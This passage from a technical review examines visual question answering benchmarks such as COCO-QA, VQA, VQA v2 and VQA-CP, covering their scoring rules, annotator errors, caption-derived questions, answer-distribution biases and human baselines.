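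*Tutorial on Answering Questions about Images with Deep Learning* (2016) lists further cautions about scoring with WordNet. WordNet includes "garbage can" but not "garbage bin", and different versions can give different scores. Many words have several senses, and DAQUAR's scoring program uses whichever pair of senses is most similar. This works fairly well with a small vocabulary of indoor objects, but the tutorial advises care with other subjects and says a good threshold depends on the dataset. Ren and colleagues kept DAQUAR's threshold of 0.9 for COCO-QA, even though COCO-QA covers streets, animals, food and sport.

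WUPS can also score questions with several reference answers, but the score depends on how those answers are combined. Jolly and colleagues applied it to the same model that scored 54.2% under the consensus rule. The model scored 47.9% when they averaged its similarity to all the annotators' answers, and 64.2% when they counted only the most similar one. Researchers still use WUPS; for example, *Towards Fine-Grained Video Question Answering* (2025) reports WUPS 0.9 for questions about videos, with the original factor of 0.1.

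### Errors from people and errors from captions

People sometimes write questions that have no right answer. Four annotators answered "yes" to "Would you like to fly in that?" and six answered "no", so either reply earns full marks. Such a question measures only whether a system answers "yes" or "no" rather than something else.

Some questions have a right answer that the picture doesn't contain, such as "How many calories are in this pizza?" Because annotators had to guess when they were unsure, the recorded answers to these questions look much like the answers to any other. Agrawal and colleagues published a count of nearly 2.5 million answers, in which "unknown", "don't know" and "not sure" together appear about 3,500 times, or 0.14% of the total.

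The annotators' own statements of confidence are a better guide. Agrawal and colleagues made a cleaner training set by keeping only the answers that annotators were confident about, and only the questions with at least five such answers. This removed 6.8% of the questions. A model trained on the cleaner set scored about one point lower than one trained on everything, but the test still contained the doubtful questions, so this result doesn't show that those questions are harmless.

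A third kind of error comes from careless answers. One question in the dataset is "Why would you say this woman is strong?" Five annotators answered "yes". The other five gave sensible explanations, such as "headstand", "handstand" and "can stand on her head", each worded differently. A system that replies "yes" gets full marks for an answer that makes no sense, while "handstand" gets 30%.

The typical scoring error in COCO-QA is a true answer marked wrong because the caption's writer used a different word. *Stacked Attention Networks for Image Question Answering* gives an example in which the model answered "vase" and the answer key has "pot". If ten annotators had answered the question, some would probably have written "vase", and the model's answer would have earned at least part of the mark.

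Location questions have this problem even when people agree on what things are called. The answer key for "Where is the cat observing the dishwasher?" is "kitchen", and one of Ren and colleagues' models answered "chair". If the cat was sitting on a chair in the kitchen, both answers are true, but only the one the caption writer happened to mention is scored as correct. Accepting several answers doesn't completely solve this, as the "where" questions in the VQA dataset show.

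COCO-QA's answer key mostly lowers the scores of systems that recognize what is in the image but use a different word for it. The VQA dataset's key does the same on questions that need a phrase, but on yes/no questions it gives credit to systems that answer without using the image.

### How well people do

People who saw the photographs scored 83.3% on the VQA dataset. This figure measures how far people agree with each other, since the annotators' answers are the only answer key. Scores vary widely with the type of question. Agrawal and colleagues report 95.8% for yes/no questions and 95.6% for questions that begin with "what sport", but 43.6% for "where" and 21.5% for "why". Kafle and Kanan found that for over 59% of the "why" questions, no three annotators gave the same answer word for word.

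In many of the cases where the exact comparison marked people wrong, they had evidently seen what they needed but worded the answer differently. Agrawal and colleagues also gave people 3,000 of the questions in a multiple-choice version with 18 options. On questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers, the average person's score rose from 69.7% to 84.6%. On yes/no questions, where wording can't vary, it stayed at about 94%.

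A system can score higher than 83.3%. In the earlier example with eight "yes" answers and two "no" answers, each person who said "yes" agrees with seven others and gets full marks, and each person who said "no" agrees with one other and gets 1/3. The people average 87%, while a system that says "yes" gets 100%.

The difference is much larger for questions with varied answers. Kafle and Kanan reproduce the ten answers to "Where is the dog?" Two people wrote "on floor", and the other eight each wrote something different, such as "floor", "inside", "near food bowl" or "feeding station". Scoring each person's answer against the other nine gives an average of just under 7%, but a system that answers "on floor" gets 60%. A system could therefore exceed the human score by learning which wording is most common, even if it interprets images no better than people do. It could never reach 100%, because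 many questions have no answer that four people share.

For COCO-QA, there seems to be no published human score at all. Ren and colleagues leave the place for it blank in their results, and Kafle and Kanan write "N/A" in one table and leave a gap in another. The stacked attention model, which researchers tested on all three benchmarks, shows what is missing:

| Benchmark | Stacked attention model | People |
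|---|---|---|
| DAQUAR, full | 29.3% | 50.2% |
| DAQUAR, reduced | 46.2% | 60.3% |
| VQA dataset | 58.9% | 83.3% |
| COCO-QA | 61.6% | none published |

(For DAQUAR, the model's scores cover only the questions with one-word answers.)

On the VQA dataset, the model scores 24 points below people. On COCO-QA, it is marked wrong on 38% of the questions, but we don't know how many of those a person would also miss. The review of the model's mistakes suggests that the answer key is wrong or doubtful for about 14% of the test questions. If so, a person who saw everything correctly but disagreed with the key on all of those questions would score about 86%.

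Even that could be too high, because the review covered only questions that the model got wrong. The model had trained on tens of thousands of answers taken from captions, and could have learned to answer "pot" where most people would say "vase". A person without that training might miss questions that the model got right. DAQUAR gives some reason to expect this. It also has only one accepted answer per question, and people who answered the full set matched it only half the time, although the cluttered, badly lit rooms in its images must account for some of their misses.

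Without a human score for COCO-QA, the model's higher figure in the table doesn't show that it is closer to human ability there than on the VQA dataset. The missing score also makes it impossible to tell whether later gains on COCO-QA came from recognising more in the pictures or from predicting the caption writers' choice of words. Several people could provide a first estimate of human accuracy by answering a few hundred of the test questions.

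## What captions mention, and whether a caption is enough to answer

COCO-QA's program can only ask about what the caption writer mentioned. Kafle and Kanan count this as COCO-QA's second major shortcoming, after the program's errors.

The captions of a single photograph cover a narrow range. In *Ask Me Anything*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2015) used the 256 most common words in COCO's training captions, excluding words like "a" and "on", and observed that a photograph typically has only five to eight of them.

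### Words in captions and words in questions

Mostafazadeh and colleagues counted how often captions and questions about the same 5,000 COCO photographs name an object that COCO's annotators had outlined in the picture. The questions came from COCO-QA, the VQA dataset, and the researchers' own set of conversational questions. Captions named these objects most often, followed by the conversational questions. COCO-QA and VQA questions named them less often because the object is often the answer. For example, "What is the man riding?" doesn't mention the horse.

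Captions also had the largest vocabulary, which Mostafazadeh and colleagues attributed to their longer and more descriptive sentences. The amount of text probably matters too, since more text usually contains more distinct words. Each photograph has five captions, but only three VQA questions and about one COCO-QA question. The conversational questions are a fairer comparison because there are also five per photograph. They had a smaller vocabulary than the captions but used more abstract words, such as "think" and "win".

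In one example, an automatic captioning system described a picture as "A man standing next to a motorcycle." People who saw the same picture asked "Was anyone injured in the crash?" and "What caused this accident?" A parser could get "man" or "motorcycle" from this literal description, but nothing about a crash.

The choice of photographs narrows the subject matter further. COCO's collectors searched for a fixed set of object categories, and "cat" and "dog" are the fourth and fifth most frequent words in the conversational questions about COCO images. "Wedding", "injured" and "accident" rank at the bottom. This limit affects the VQA dataset as much as COCO-QA.

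Agrawal and colleagues found that COCO's captions differ significantly from the questions and answers in the VQA dataset in their nouns, verbs and adjectives (Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, *p* < .001). This test adds up the frequencies of the items in the same order for each collection and takes the largest gap between the two running totals. If both collections followed the same distribution, a gap this large would occur less than once in a thousand times.

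The result shows that there is a difference, but not how large it is. With 100,000 words in each collection, a largest gap of 0.9 percentage points would be enough for *p* < .001. Some of the difference must come from how the sentences are phrased. Many of the questions begin with "what color", but someone describing a photograph has little reason to use the word "color". A caption and a question can therefore use different words and still be about the same thing.

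### People who read a caption instead of seeing the photograph

A better test of whether captions are enough is to ask people to answer questions from them. Agrawal and colleagues gave some people only the question, some the question with one human-written caption, and some the question with the photograph.

| What people received | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40.81% | 67.60% | 25.77% | 21.22% |
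| Question and caption | 57.47% | 78.97% | 39.68% | 44.41% |
| Question and photograph | 83.30% | 95.77% | 83.39% | 72.67% |

The scores with a caption come from 3,000 questions about 1,000 training photographs, while the other two rows cover the test questions. A sample that size could easily be off by a point or two, but not by enough to change the order of the rows.

Reading a caption added about 17 points, and seeing the photograph added another 26. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the questions require a deeper understanding of the image than captions usually capture. They also write that generic captions are "of little use" for such questions, which seems too strong, since a one-sentence caption closes 39% of the gap between guessing and seeing the photograph.

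That 39% is also a rough estimate of the share of questions a caption answers. It assumes that a caption either answers a question as well as the photograph would or doesn't help at all. On the same assumption, the scores imply that captions answer 24% of number questions, 40% of yes/no questions and 45% of the others. The true shares are probably lower, because a caption can improve a guess without containing the answer. Knowing that the picture shows a kitchen, for example, makes it easier to guess the colour of the fridge.

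Scores are lowest on number questions, perhaps because caption writers count only the main objects, if they count anything, while the questions can be about details such as slices of pizza. The 79% on yes/no questions is only 8 points higher than the score from always answering "yes".

Agrawal and colleagues repeated the experiment with the dataset's clip-art scenes, for which they had collected captions in the same way. People scored 43.27% with the question alone, 54.34% with the question and a caption, and 87.49% with the question and the picture, so the caption raised accuracy by only a quarter as much as the picture did.

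These experiments used one caption per picture, and people who read all five would probably have done better. On COCO-QA, a person who read the caption that a question came from could nearly always answer it without seeing the photograph, but might have to guess after reading only one of the other four.

### Models that read human captions

A simple model scored higher with a human caption than with features from the image. Agrawal and colleagues represented each question by its words, ignoring most of their order, and combined this with either features from an object-recognition network or a list of the common words in the caption. The model scored 54.70% with the caption, 52.64% with the image features and 48.09% with the question alone.

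The comparison isn't quite even. COCO's test captions are private, so the model with captions was tested on the validation questions and the model with images on the test questions. The model with images could therefore also train on the validation questions, which gave it more training examples. The model with captions still scored higher, even though having fewer examples should have put it at a disadvantage.

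The caption's advantage was largest on questions whose answer a caption is likely to name. On questions that begin with "what is", the model scored 23.57% with the question alone, 34.28% with the image and 43.88% with the caption. On questions that begin with "is the", all three scores were between 69% and 71%.

People did much better with the photograph than with a caption, so the photographs contain a lot of information that the captions leave out. The model's image features evidently captured little of that information. Even the best model in Agrawal and colleagues' paper, which received the photographs and processed the questions with a stronger network, scored 57.75% on the test questions, about the same as people who had read only a caption.

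### Adding generated captions

Wu and colleagues tested captions as an addition to the image, and used captions that a program had written. Their starting point was an attribute model from Wu, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *What Value Do Explicit High Level Concepts Have in Vision to Language*, by many of the same researchers. The combined system works as follows:

1. A network that can already recognise objects learns to predict which of the 256 common caption words, or attributes, fit a photograph. It examines the whole photograph and about 50 regions, and keeps the highest probability for each word.
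2. A captioning network turns the 256 probabilities into five captions.
3. The system takes the captioning network's internal state after the last word of each caption and averages the five states into 512 numbers.
4. An answering network receives the 256 probabilities, the 512 caption numbers and the question, and produces an answer.

A fuller version also looks up the five most probable attributes in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and gives the answering network a summary of the text it finds.

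| What the answering network received besides the question | COCO-QA | VQA validation |
|---|---|---|
| Features from an object-recognition network | 50.73% | 44.93% |
| Features from the same network after training on caption words | 58.34% | 50.01% |
| Probabilities of the 256 attributes | 61.38% | 51.60% |
| Attributes and generated captions | 69.02% | 55.04% |
| Attributes, generated captions and DBpedia text | 69.73% | 55.96% |

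Generated captions raised the score by 7.64 points on COCO-QA and by 3.44 on the VQA dataset. But the attribute model had already learned from captions, because its 256 words and its training labels both came from them. Compared with the first row, everything the system learned from captions added about 18 points on COCO-QA and 10 on the VQA dataset.

The captioning network receives only the 256 probabilities, not the photograph. The answering network receives the same probabilities, so the captions can't add any information about a particular picture. They can add knowledge of how people describe pictures, such as which words tend to occur together. The gain on both benchmarks therefore shows that this knowledge helps a model answer questions, not that the model recognised more in the photographs.

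### Whether COCO-QA's origin explains the gain

Wu and colleagues also compared two other versions of the system, one given DBpedia text and captions, the other DBpedia text and attributes. The version with captions did better on COCO-QA (64.31% to 63.07%) but worse on the VQA dataset (52.31% to 53.79%). They say it is unsurprising that captions help on COCO-QA, because its questions were made from COCO captions.

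This reversal fits their explanation, but the differences are small and one of the figures is doubtful. Wu and colleagues' scores for each question type, weighted by the number of test questions of that type, average 63.7% for the version with captions, not 64.31%. The lower figure would roughly halve that version's lead on COCO-QA.

The larger gain from adding captions to attributes seems to support the explanation too, since it is more than twice as big on COCO-QA. But the two benchmarks contain different mixtures of questions. Comparing similar questions gives a different picture:

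| Kind of question | COCO-QA, without and with captions | VQA validation, without and with captions |
|---|---|---|
| Object ("what is" in VQA) | 63.92% → 71.30% | 34.63% → 42.21% |
| Number ("how many") | 51.83% → 69.98% | 39.14% → 46.61% |
| Colour ("what colour") | 57.29% → 61.50% | 39.07% → 48.65% |
| Location ("where") | 54.84% → 60.98% | 21.42% → 25.92% |
| Yes/no (for example, "is the") | none | 73.22% → 74.63% |

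For object questions, the gains from captions are nearly equal on COCO-QA and the VQA dataset. For colour questions, the gain is more than twice as large on VQA, even though its questions don't come from captions. The overall gain is smaller on VQA largely because it includes yes/no questions, which COCO-QA lacks and captions hardly help with.

COCO-QA and the VQA dataset score answers differently, so gains on the two can't be compared exactly. A newly correct answer on COCO-QA always adds a full mark, but on the VQA dataset it may replace an answer that had already earned 30% or 60%, so the same improvement in a model can add fewer points. This makes it harder to attribute the VQA dataset's larger gain on colour questions to the scoring rules.

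Only number questions gained far more on COCO-QA, 18 points against 7. This could be because COCO-QA's program makes a number question only when a caption writer has given a number. The captioning network described one photograph as "Two giraffes are standing in a grassy field", and a COCO-QA question about that picture might well ask how many giraffes there are. In the VQA dataset, however, "how many" questions can be about things that nobody would count in a caption.

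The other scores for number questions don't fit this explanation well. If the captions supplied the numbers, a version with captions but no attributes should also do well, yet the version with captions and DBpedia text scored only 55.13%. Adding DBpedia text to attributes and captions raised the score from 69.98% to 75.33%, although an encyclopedia entry about giraffes has no information about how many are in a photograph. Wu and colleagues call the improvement in counting surprising. They suggest that some counting questions don't use the labels in COCO's captions, but the wording of all COCO-QA's counting questions comes from those captions. The scores may vary by several points from one training run to the next.

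Number questions also make up only 7% of COCO-QA's test questions. If they had gained 7.5 points, as on the VQA dataset, the overall gain would have been about 6.9 points instead of 7.6. COCO-QA's origin in captions may therefore explain some of the difference between the two overall gains, but most of it comes from the mix of questions.

### Which captions the captioning network had seen

COCO-QA's test answers are words from captions of COCO's validation photographs. If the captioning network had trained on those captions, it could have memorised some of the answers. The 256 probabilities are almost unique to each photograph, so the network could have learned to reproduce its caption from them.

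Wu and colleagues write that the network trained on captions from "the MS COCO training set", which may or may not include some of COCO's validation photographs. A later version of the work, *Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering Based on Attributes and External Knowledge* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2016), evaluates captions on a widely used division of COCO that sets aside 5,000 validation photographs for development and 5,000 for testing. Some researchers leave out the other 30,504 validation photographs and train on the official 82,783 training photographs. Others add them, as *Fast Image Caption Generation with Position Alignment* (2019) does, for a total of 113,287. If Wu and colleagues used the larger set, their network trained on the captions of about three-quarters of COCO's validation photographs.

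The size of the network's vocabulary suggests that it used the smaller set. The Adelaide researchers who built the system kept every word that occurred at least five times in the training captions. Tanti, Gatt and Camilleri (2017) used the same cutoff in *Where to put the Image in an Image Caption Generator* and state that they trained on 82,783 COCO photographs. Both groups also used Flickr8k and Flickr30k, two smaller collections of captioned photographs.

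| Vocabulary | Flickr8k | Flickr30k | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide captioning network | 2,538 | 7,414 | 8,791 |
| Tanti and colleagues | 2,539 | 7,415 | 8,792 |

The counts differ by one in all three collections, probably because one group counted a special symbol that the other didn't. *Fast Image Caption Generation with Position Alignment* uses the larger COCO training set and has a vocabulary of 10,201 words under the same five-occurrence rule. The Adelaide network's 8,791 words therefore almost certainly came from the official training captions. The network could have trained on more captions than it drew its vocabulary from, but that would be odd.

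Near-copies of the test photographs are unlikely to have revealed the answers either, because Lin and colleagues removed near-duplicates across COCO's training, validation and test sets. They also grouped images by photographer and date when dividing them into those sets.

The captioning network had probably not seen the test answers, but it had learned from captions that people wrote under the same instructions. Learning from such captions can help a model choose the word a caption writer would use, which COCO-QA rewards. We can't distinguish this benefit from better recognition of what the picture shows using the overall scores alone.

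Wu, Shen and colleagues tested how well a model answers COCO-QA questions when it has a correct list of caption words. For each test photograph, they replaced the predicted attribute probabilities with the attributes that occurred in its human captions. The score rose from 61.38% to 67.66%, so the model still got almost a third of the questions wrong. Many of COCO-QA's 430 or so possible answers can't be among the 256 attributes. A list also omits how the words are connected, so one containing "black", "white", "cat" and "dog" doesn't show which animal is black.

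### Human and generated captions on VQA v2

*Joint Image Captioning and Question Answering* (Wu, Hu and Mooney, 2018) compares human and generated captions on VQA v2, the 2017 revision of the VQA dataset, which balances the answers so that guessing works less well. The model receives the question, the captions and features of 36 objects detected in each photograph.

| Input besides the question | VQA v2 validation |
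|---|---|
| Human captions, no photograph | 59.6% |
| Photograph, no captions | 63.2% |
| Photograph and general generated captions | 64.6% |
| Photograph and generated captions related to the question | 65.8% |
| Photograph and human captions | 69.1% |

The score without captions comes from an earlier system that their model builds on, so part of each gain may come from other design changes. The three scores with both a photograph and captions are easier to compare. The model scored 3.3 points higher with human captions than with the best generated ones, which suggests that the generated captions missed or got wrong some of what people mentioned.

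The captions in the fourth row depend on the question. While training the captioning part, the system selects the human caption that would move the model's image features in the direction closest to the change needed for the correct answer. If the question is about a dog, this should favour a caption that mentions the dog. This overcomes some of the limitation in COCO-QA, where caption writers chose what to mention without a question in mind. The improvement over general captions was 1.2 points.

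With human captions and no photograph, the model came within 3.6 points of the earlier system with the photograph and no captions. People answering the original VQA questions scored almost 26 points lower with a single caption than with the photograph. The model had more than one caption per photograph, and the earlier system got much less out of the photographs than people do, so the small gap between the two systems doesn't show that captions contain almost everything the questions ask about.

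Wu, Hu and Mooney also turned the comparison around and used visual questions to measure captions. They define a caption's informativeness as

informativeness = (*s* − *s*₀) / *s*₀

where *s* is the model's score on the questions with the captions and *s*₀ is its score when the caption features are set to zero. If captions raise a score from 63.2% to 65.8%, their informativeness is 2.6/63.2, or about 4%. Older measures compare a generated caption's wording with that of human captions, so they can penalise a caption for including a detail that the human writers left out. This one rewards such a detail if it helps with a question.

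The result depends on the model as well as the caption, because the model is also given the photograph. A caption that says there are two giraffes won't raise the score if the model can already count them in the photograph.

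## How answers and question types are distributed

A model can score points on a benchmark without using the image, by giving the most common answer to each type of question. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the VQA dataset, "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of the questions that begin with "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that begin with "How many".

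If a model knows only the type of each question, its best policy is to give that type's most common answer every time. With one accepted answer per question, it scores

score = Σ *w*ₜ × *m*ₜ

where *w*ₜ is the share of the questions that belong to type *t*, and *m*ₜ is the share of those questions that have the type's most common answer. Designers can lower this score by spreading the answers within each type more evenly. The weights matter for another reason too, because a type with a large weight dominates the overall score of every model, including those that use the images well.

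### How COCO-QA thins out common answers

Ren and colleagues had seen how well guessing worked on DAQUAR, so they added a final stage to COCO-QA's program:

1. The program drops answers that are too rare. In an early version of the dataset, the cutoff was around 20 occurrences in the training set and 10 in the test set.
2. It shuffles the remaining question-answer pairs.
3. It goes through the pairs one at a time and decides at random whether to keep each one. The more questions it has already kept with the same answer, the less likely it is to keep another.

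For a question *q* with answer *a*, the probability of keeping the pair is

*p*(*q*, *a*) = 1 if count(*a*) ≤ *K*

*p*(*q*, *a*) = exp(−(count(*a*) − *K*) / *K*₂) otherwise

where count(*a*) is the number of pairs with answer *a* that the program has kept so far. Ren and colleagues set *K* to 100 and *K*₂ to 200. When the program has 100 questions with the answer "horse", it is still certain to keep the next one. At 300 the probability is exp(−1), or 0.37, and at 500 it is exp(−2), or 0.14.

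The shuffling matters because early pairs are the most likely to be included. Without it, the photographs at the start of the file would supply most of the questions with common answers.

This rule shrinks large differences between answers. On average, an answer with 1,000 candidate questions has about 440 in the dataset, and one with 10,000 candidates has about 880, so a ratio of ten to one becomes two to one.

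### What the correction achieved

Ren and colleagues report that the correction cut the "mode composition" of the test set from 24.98% to 7.30%. The most common answer in COCO-QA, "two", accounts for only 2.65% of the dataset (3,116 questions), so mode composition does not appear to be the share of the single most common answer.

The 7.30% does match another published number, the score from giving the most common answer for each of the four question types. The early version of the paper has the same match at a different value, with 6.65% for both, and its figures for each type show how the total arises:

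| Type | Share of test questions | Most common answer | Share of the type with that answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.13% | cat | 2.11% | 1.50 |
| Number | 6.66% | two | 35.84% | 2.39 |
| Colour | 15.64% | white | 13.87% | 2.17 |
| Location | 6.57% | room | 8.93% | 0.59 |
| Total | 100% | | | 6.65 |

The published percentage is almost certainly the combined share of four answers, one per question type. If the 24.98% was calculated the same way, a model limited to those four answers could have got about a quarter of the questions right before the correction. A NIPS reviewer also found the figure unclear and asked whether the reduction was within each type or across all questions.

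A second check, on the constants, comes out worse. Past 100, each further question with the same answer takes more and more candidates. The average number of candidates needed to reach a count of *n* is approximately

*N*(*n*) ≈ *K* + *K*₂ × [exp((*n* − *K*) / *K*₂) − 1]

For *n* = 3,116, this gives about 700 million candidate questions with the answer "two". COCO-QA's photographs have about 616,000 captions. If every caption had produced a question with the answer "two", the program would have kept about 1,700 of those questions.

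Running the program separately on the training and test sets wouldn't resolve this. In their reply to the NIPS reviewers, Ren and colleagues count 2,094 questions with the answer "two", or 2.65%, which fits the training set alone. Reaching 2,094 would take about 4.3 million candidates, but the training photographs have only about 414,000 captions. The remaining 1,022 in the test set would need only about 20,000 candidates, which is possible. The published constants and counts therefore can't both be right for the released dataset. The cutoff for rare answers doesn't quite fit either, since the reply lists "lake" and "cups" with 12 training questions each.

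The answers are spread fairly evenly for a dataset of this kind, but far from uniformly. The reply gives "bed", with 589 training questions, as the median answer. This must mean that half of the questions have an answer at least as common as "bed". It can't be the median over the different answers, because about 430 of them share 78,736 questions, an average of 183 each. Fewer than 70 answers cover the half of the questions with the most common answers.

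The correction also has a design weakness because it limits how often an answer occurs in the whole dataset, regardless of the question. The table shows that "two" is only 2.65% of all answers but more than a third of the answers to number questions, which a model can easily recognise from the words "how many". The correction can do little to reduce that share, since number questions have few possible answers and caption writers rarely state the number one.

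Goyal and colleagues also argue that making every answer equally common across a dataset wouldn't stop a model from guessing, because questions that begin with "Is there a clock" could still have the answer "yes" 98% of the time. The answer prior for a given question, *p*(*a* | *q*), needs to be spread out instead.

### The VQA dataset's answers

Agrawal and colleagues did not limit how often common answers appear in the VQA dataset, and its answers are much more concentrated than COCO-QA's, although it has far more of them.

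| | COCO-QA | VQA dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers | 430 | 105,969 |
| Share covered by the ten most common | 19.71% | 51.13% |
| Share covered by the 1,000 most common | 100% | 82.8% |
| Yes/no questions | none | about 38% |
| Most common answer | "two", 2.65% | "yes", about 23% |

Most of these figures come from Kafle and Kanan's survey, which gives the number of COCO-QA answers as 430 in a table and 435 in the text. Agrawal and colleagues report that 38.37% of the questions are yes/no questions and that 58.83% of the answers to those are "yes", which gives the 23% for "yes".

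The ten most common answers in the VQA dataset are "yes", "no", "2", "1", "white", "3", "red", "blue", "4" and "green". Together they cover about 51% of questions, with "yes" and "no" alone covering about 38%. The other eight cover roughly 13% of all questions, or about 21% of those that are not yes/no questions, which is close to the 20% that COCO-QA's ten most common answers cover. Apart from its yes/no questions, then, the VQA dataset is not much more concentrated in its most common answers than COCO-QA. The main difference is that VQA has a long tail of answers that each occur only a few times.

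The most common number, two, makes up a similar share of all answers in the VQA dataset and COCO-QA. In the VQA dataset, number questions are 12.31% of all questions and "2" is 26% of their answers, so it is about 3.2% of all answers. In COCO-QA, "two" is 2.65% of all answers.

Giving the most common answer for each question type scores 37.54% on the VQA dataset and 7.30% on COCO-QA. The datasets differ somewhat less than these scores suggest, because Agrawal and colleagues sort VQA questions into many narrow types by their opening words, which makes guessing easier, and because VQA's consensus rule gives credit for minority answers. But answering "yes" to every question, which doesn't use question types, still scores 29.66% on VQA.

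The excess of "yes" answers arises because the question writers could see the photograph, so they mostly asked questions such as "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" when there was one. Goyal and colleagues found that answering "yes" to every question that begins with "Do you see a" scores 87%. COCO-QA avoids this bias only because it has no yes/no questions.

Some questions have predictable answers because of what the world is like. "What color are the trees?" was asked 73 times, and the majority answer was "green" 70 times. Changing how workers write questions would not make the answers to this one much more varied.

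### Questions that appear in both training and test sets

A model can also exploit the overlap between COCO-QA's training and test questions. Ren and colleagues told the NIPS reviewers that 9,072 of the 38,948 test questions (23.29%) also appear word for word in the training set. 7,284 test questions (18.70%) appear there with the same answer.

Some test questions repeat training questions but are about different photographs, so the test items themselves haven't leaked. For these repeated questions, the training set contains the right answer about 80% of the time. A program that looked up each question in the training set and repeated its answer could get up to 18.7% of the test right, compared with 7.3% for guessing by question type. It would probably get somewhat less, because a question such as "What is the color of the cat?" must occur in the training set with several answers, and the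 program would have to pick one.

One reviewer expected this kind of repetition from the way the questions are made. COCO has many photographs of giraffes, their captions tend to be alike, and similar captions produce similar questions. The template for colour questions adds to the repetition, since every question about the colour of a cat has the same wording.

### Pairs of images with different answers

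For VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues tried to make the question useless as a clue by finding a second photograph for each question, with a different answer:

1. A worker sees a question from the VQA dataset, its most common answer, and the 24 photographs that are most similar to the original according to an object-recognition network.
2. The worker picks one for which the question makes sense but the answer is different. For "What is the woman doing?", the new photograph has to have a woman in it.
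3. Ten other workers answer the question for the new photograph.

If every question had such a pair, a model without the images would have to give the same answer both times and get at least one wrong. But workers chose "not possible" for 22% of the questions, sometimes because the object was too small for similar photographs to contain it, and sometimes because no other answer was available, as with the colour of a banana. In about 9% of cases, the ten new workers gave the same majority answer as before. That leaves roughly 70% of the original questions with two photographs and two different answers.

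To measure the effect, Goyal and colleagues calculated the entropy of the answers to each question type,

*H* = −Σ *p*(*a*) log₂ *p*(*a*)

which is low when one answer dominates. If 98% of the answers are "yes" and 2% are "no", the entropy is 0.14 bits, and if they are evenly divided it is 1 bit. Averaged over the question types, the entropy rose by 56%.

Models trained on the old dataset did worse on the new one. The accuracy of MCB, the 2016 VQA challenge winner, which combines image and question features by an approximate outer product, fell from 60.36% to 54.22%. A model that received only the question, and no photographs, fell by a similar amount, from 48.21% to 41.40%, so the loss of predictable answers is enough to explain a drop of this size. Part of MCB's drop could still be because the paired photographs are hard to tell apart.

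MCB's accuracy fell most on yes/no questions, from 81.20% to 70.40%. It fell about 3 points each on number questions and on all others. When MCB was trained on all of VQA v2, which has about twice as many question-image pairs, its overall accuracy recovered to 59.14%.

The pairs also allow a stricter measure, the share of pairs for which a model answers correctly for both photographs. Another model, which weights parts of the image and the question by their relevance, scored 54.57% on VQA v2 after training on it, but answered correctly for both photographs in only 17.7% of pairs. It gave the same answer to both in 49.4% of pairs. When trained on the old data, it got both right in 13.5% of pairs and gave the same answer in 59.9%.

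Goyal and colleagues also think the skew made models hard to tell apart. In the 2016 challenge, the top four entries differed by only 0.15 points on yes/no questions, but by 7.03 points on questions that were neither yes/no nor about numbers.

### Changing the answers between training and test

VQA v2 reduced the skew but left it the same in the training and test sets, so a model could still benefit from whatever remained. Giving the most common training answer for each question type scored 35.13% on the old validation questions and still scored 32.06% on the new ones. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, addressed this with VQA-CP (Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors). They wrote no new questions and collected no new images. Instead, they divided the existing questions differently:

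1. They merged the training and validation questions, and put all questions with the same opening words and the same answer into one group. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go together if both answers are "white".
2. They assigned each whole group to either the training set or the test set, never to both.
3. They chose the groups so that nearly all the words in the test questions and answers also occur somewhere in the training set.

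A model may therefore be trained on many questions that begin with "What color is the" and have the answer "white", then tested on questions with the same opening whose usual answer is "black". The training data includes black objects and the word "black", but not "black" as the answer to a question with that opening. The researchers made two versions, one from the original VQA dataset and one from VQA v2. In the first, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

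| Model | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for each question type | 32.06% | 8.76% |
| Neural module network | 51.62% | 27.47% |
| Stacked attention model | 52.02% | 24.96% |
| MCB | 59.71% | 36.33% |

The first row should be zero in principle, because no answer to a question type occurs in both sets. It is higher because annotators disagree, so a minority answer can still earn credit. The three models below it lost between 23 and 27 points. A shortage of training data can't explain the drop, since VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training questions and VQA v2 has about 443,000. The neural module network, which assembles a separate network for each question from smaller parts, moved ahead of the stacked attention model, so the choice of split can change which model scores higher.

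These scores show that the models relied heavily on the training answers, but they do not measure how well the models recognise things. MCB scored 41.01% on the yes/no questions of VQA-CP v2, below the 50% expected from random guessing. For many question types, the training set contains only one of the two answers and the test set only the other. If every training answer to a question type is "no", it is reasonable for a model to learn to answer "no", but that answer is wrong for every question of that type in the test set.

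Giving the most common training answer earns only 19.36% on VQA-CP's yes/no questions, so a model could also earn most of the marks by giving the opposite answer, without using the image. A high score on VQA-CP is therefore convincing only if the model's developers did not use their knowledge of how the split was made.

### When one type of question dominates

Pairing images and changing the answers both affect the answers to a given question, but not how many questions there are of each type. Those numbers can distort a score even if nobody guesses.

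In COCO-QA, object questions make up 69.84% of the dataset, colour questions 16.59%, number questions 7.47% and location questions 6.10%. Overall accuracy therefore mostly measures how well a model names objects. If a model's accuracy on location questions rose from 50% to 100%, its overall accuracy would rise by about 3 points. An improvement of less than 4.5 points on object questions would have the same effect.

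One remedy is to calculate the accuracy for each type and take the plain average,

mean-per-type accuracy = (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*ₜ) / *T*

where *T* is the number of types and each *A* is the accuracy on one of them. Ren and colleagues' model that ignores word order scored 55.9% on COCO-QA in the usual way, but the unweighted mean of its four types is about 51.0%. The score falls because the model is best at the type that has the most questions. The best single model in the early version of the paper shows the same pattern, with 53.9% on object questions, 47.9% on colour, 45.3% on number and 42.6% on location. Its overall accuracy of 51.6% becomes 47.4% when each type counts equally.

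Kafle and Kanan (2017), in *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms*, describe the same problem in the VQA dataset. Improving by 15 points on questions beginning with "is" or "are" would raise a model's overall score by more than 5 points, but answering every "why" and "where" question correctly would raise it by only 4.1 points.

### TDIUC: twelve types and questions that make no sense

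Kafle and Kanan built the Task Driven Image Understanding Challenge (TDIUC), a benchmark designed around mean-per-type accuracy. Its 1,654,167 questions about 167,437 images fall into 12 types, such as colour, counting, sport, scene, position and sentiment. They took some questions from the VQA dataset and Visual Genome, generated others from the labels on objects in the images, and had 12 volunteers write those that need human judgement.

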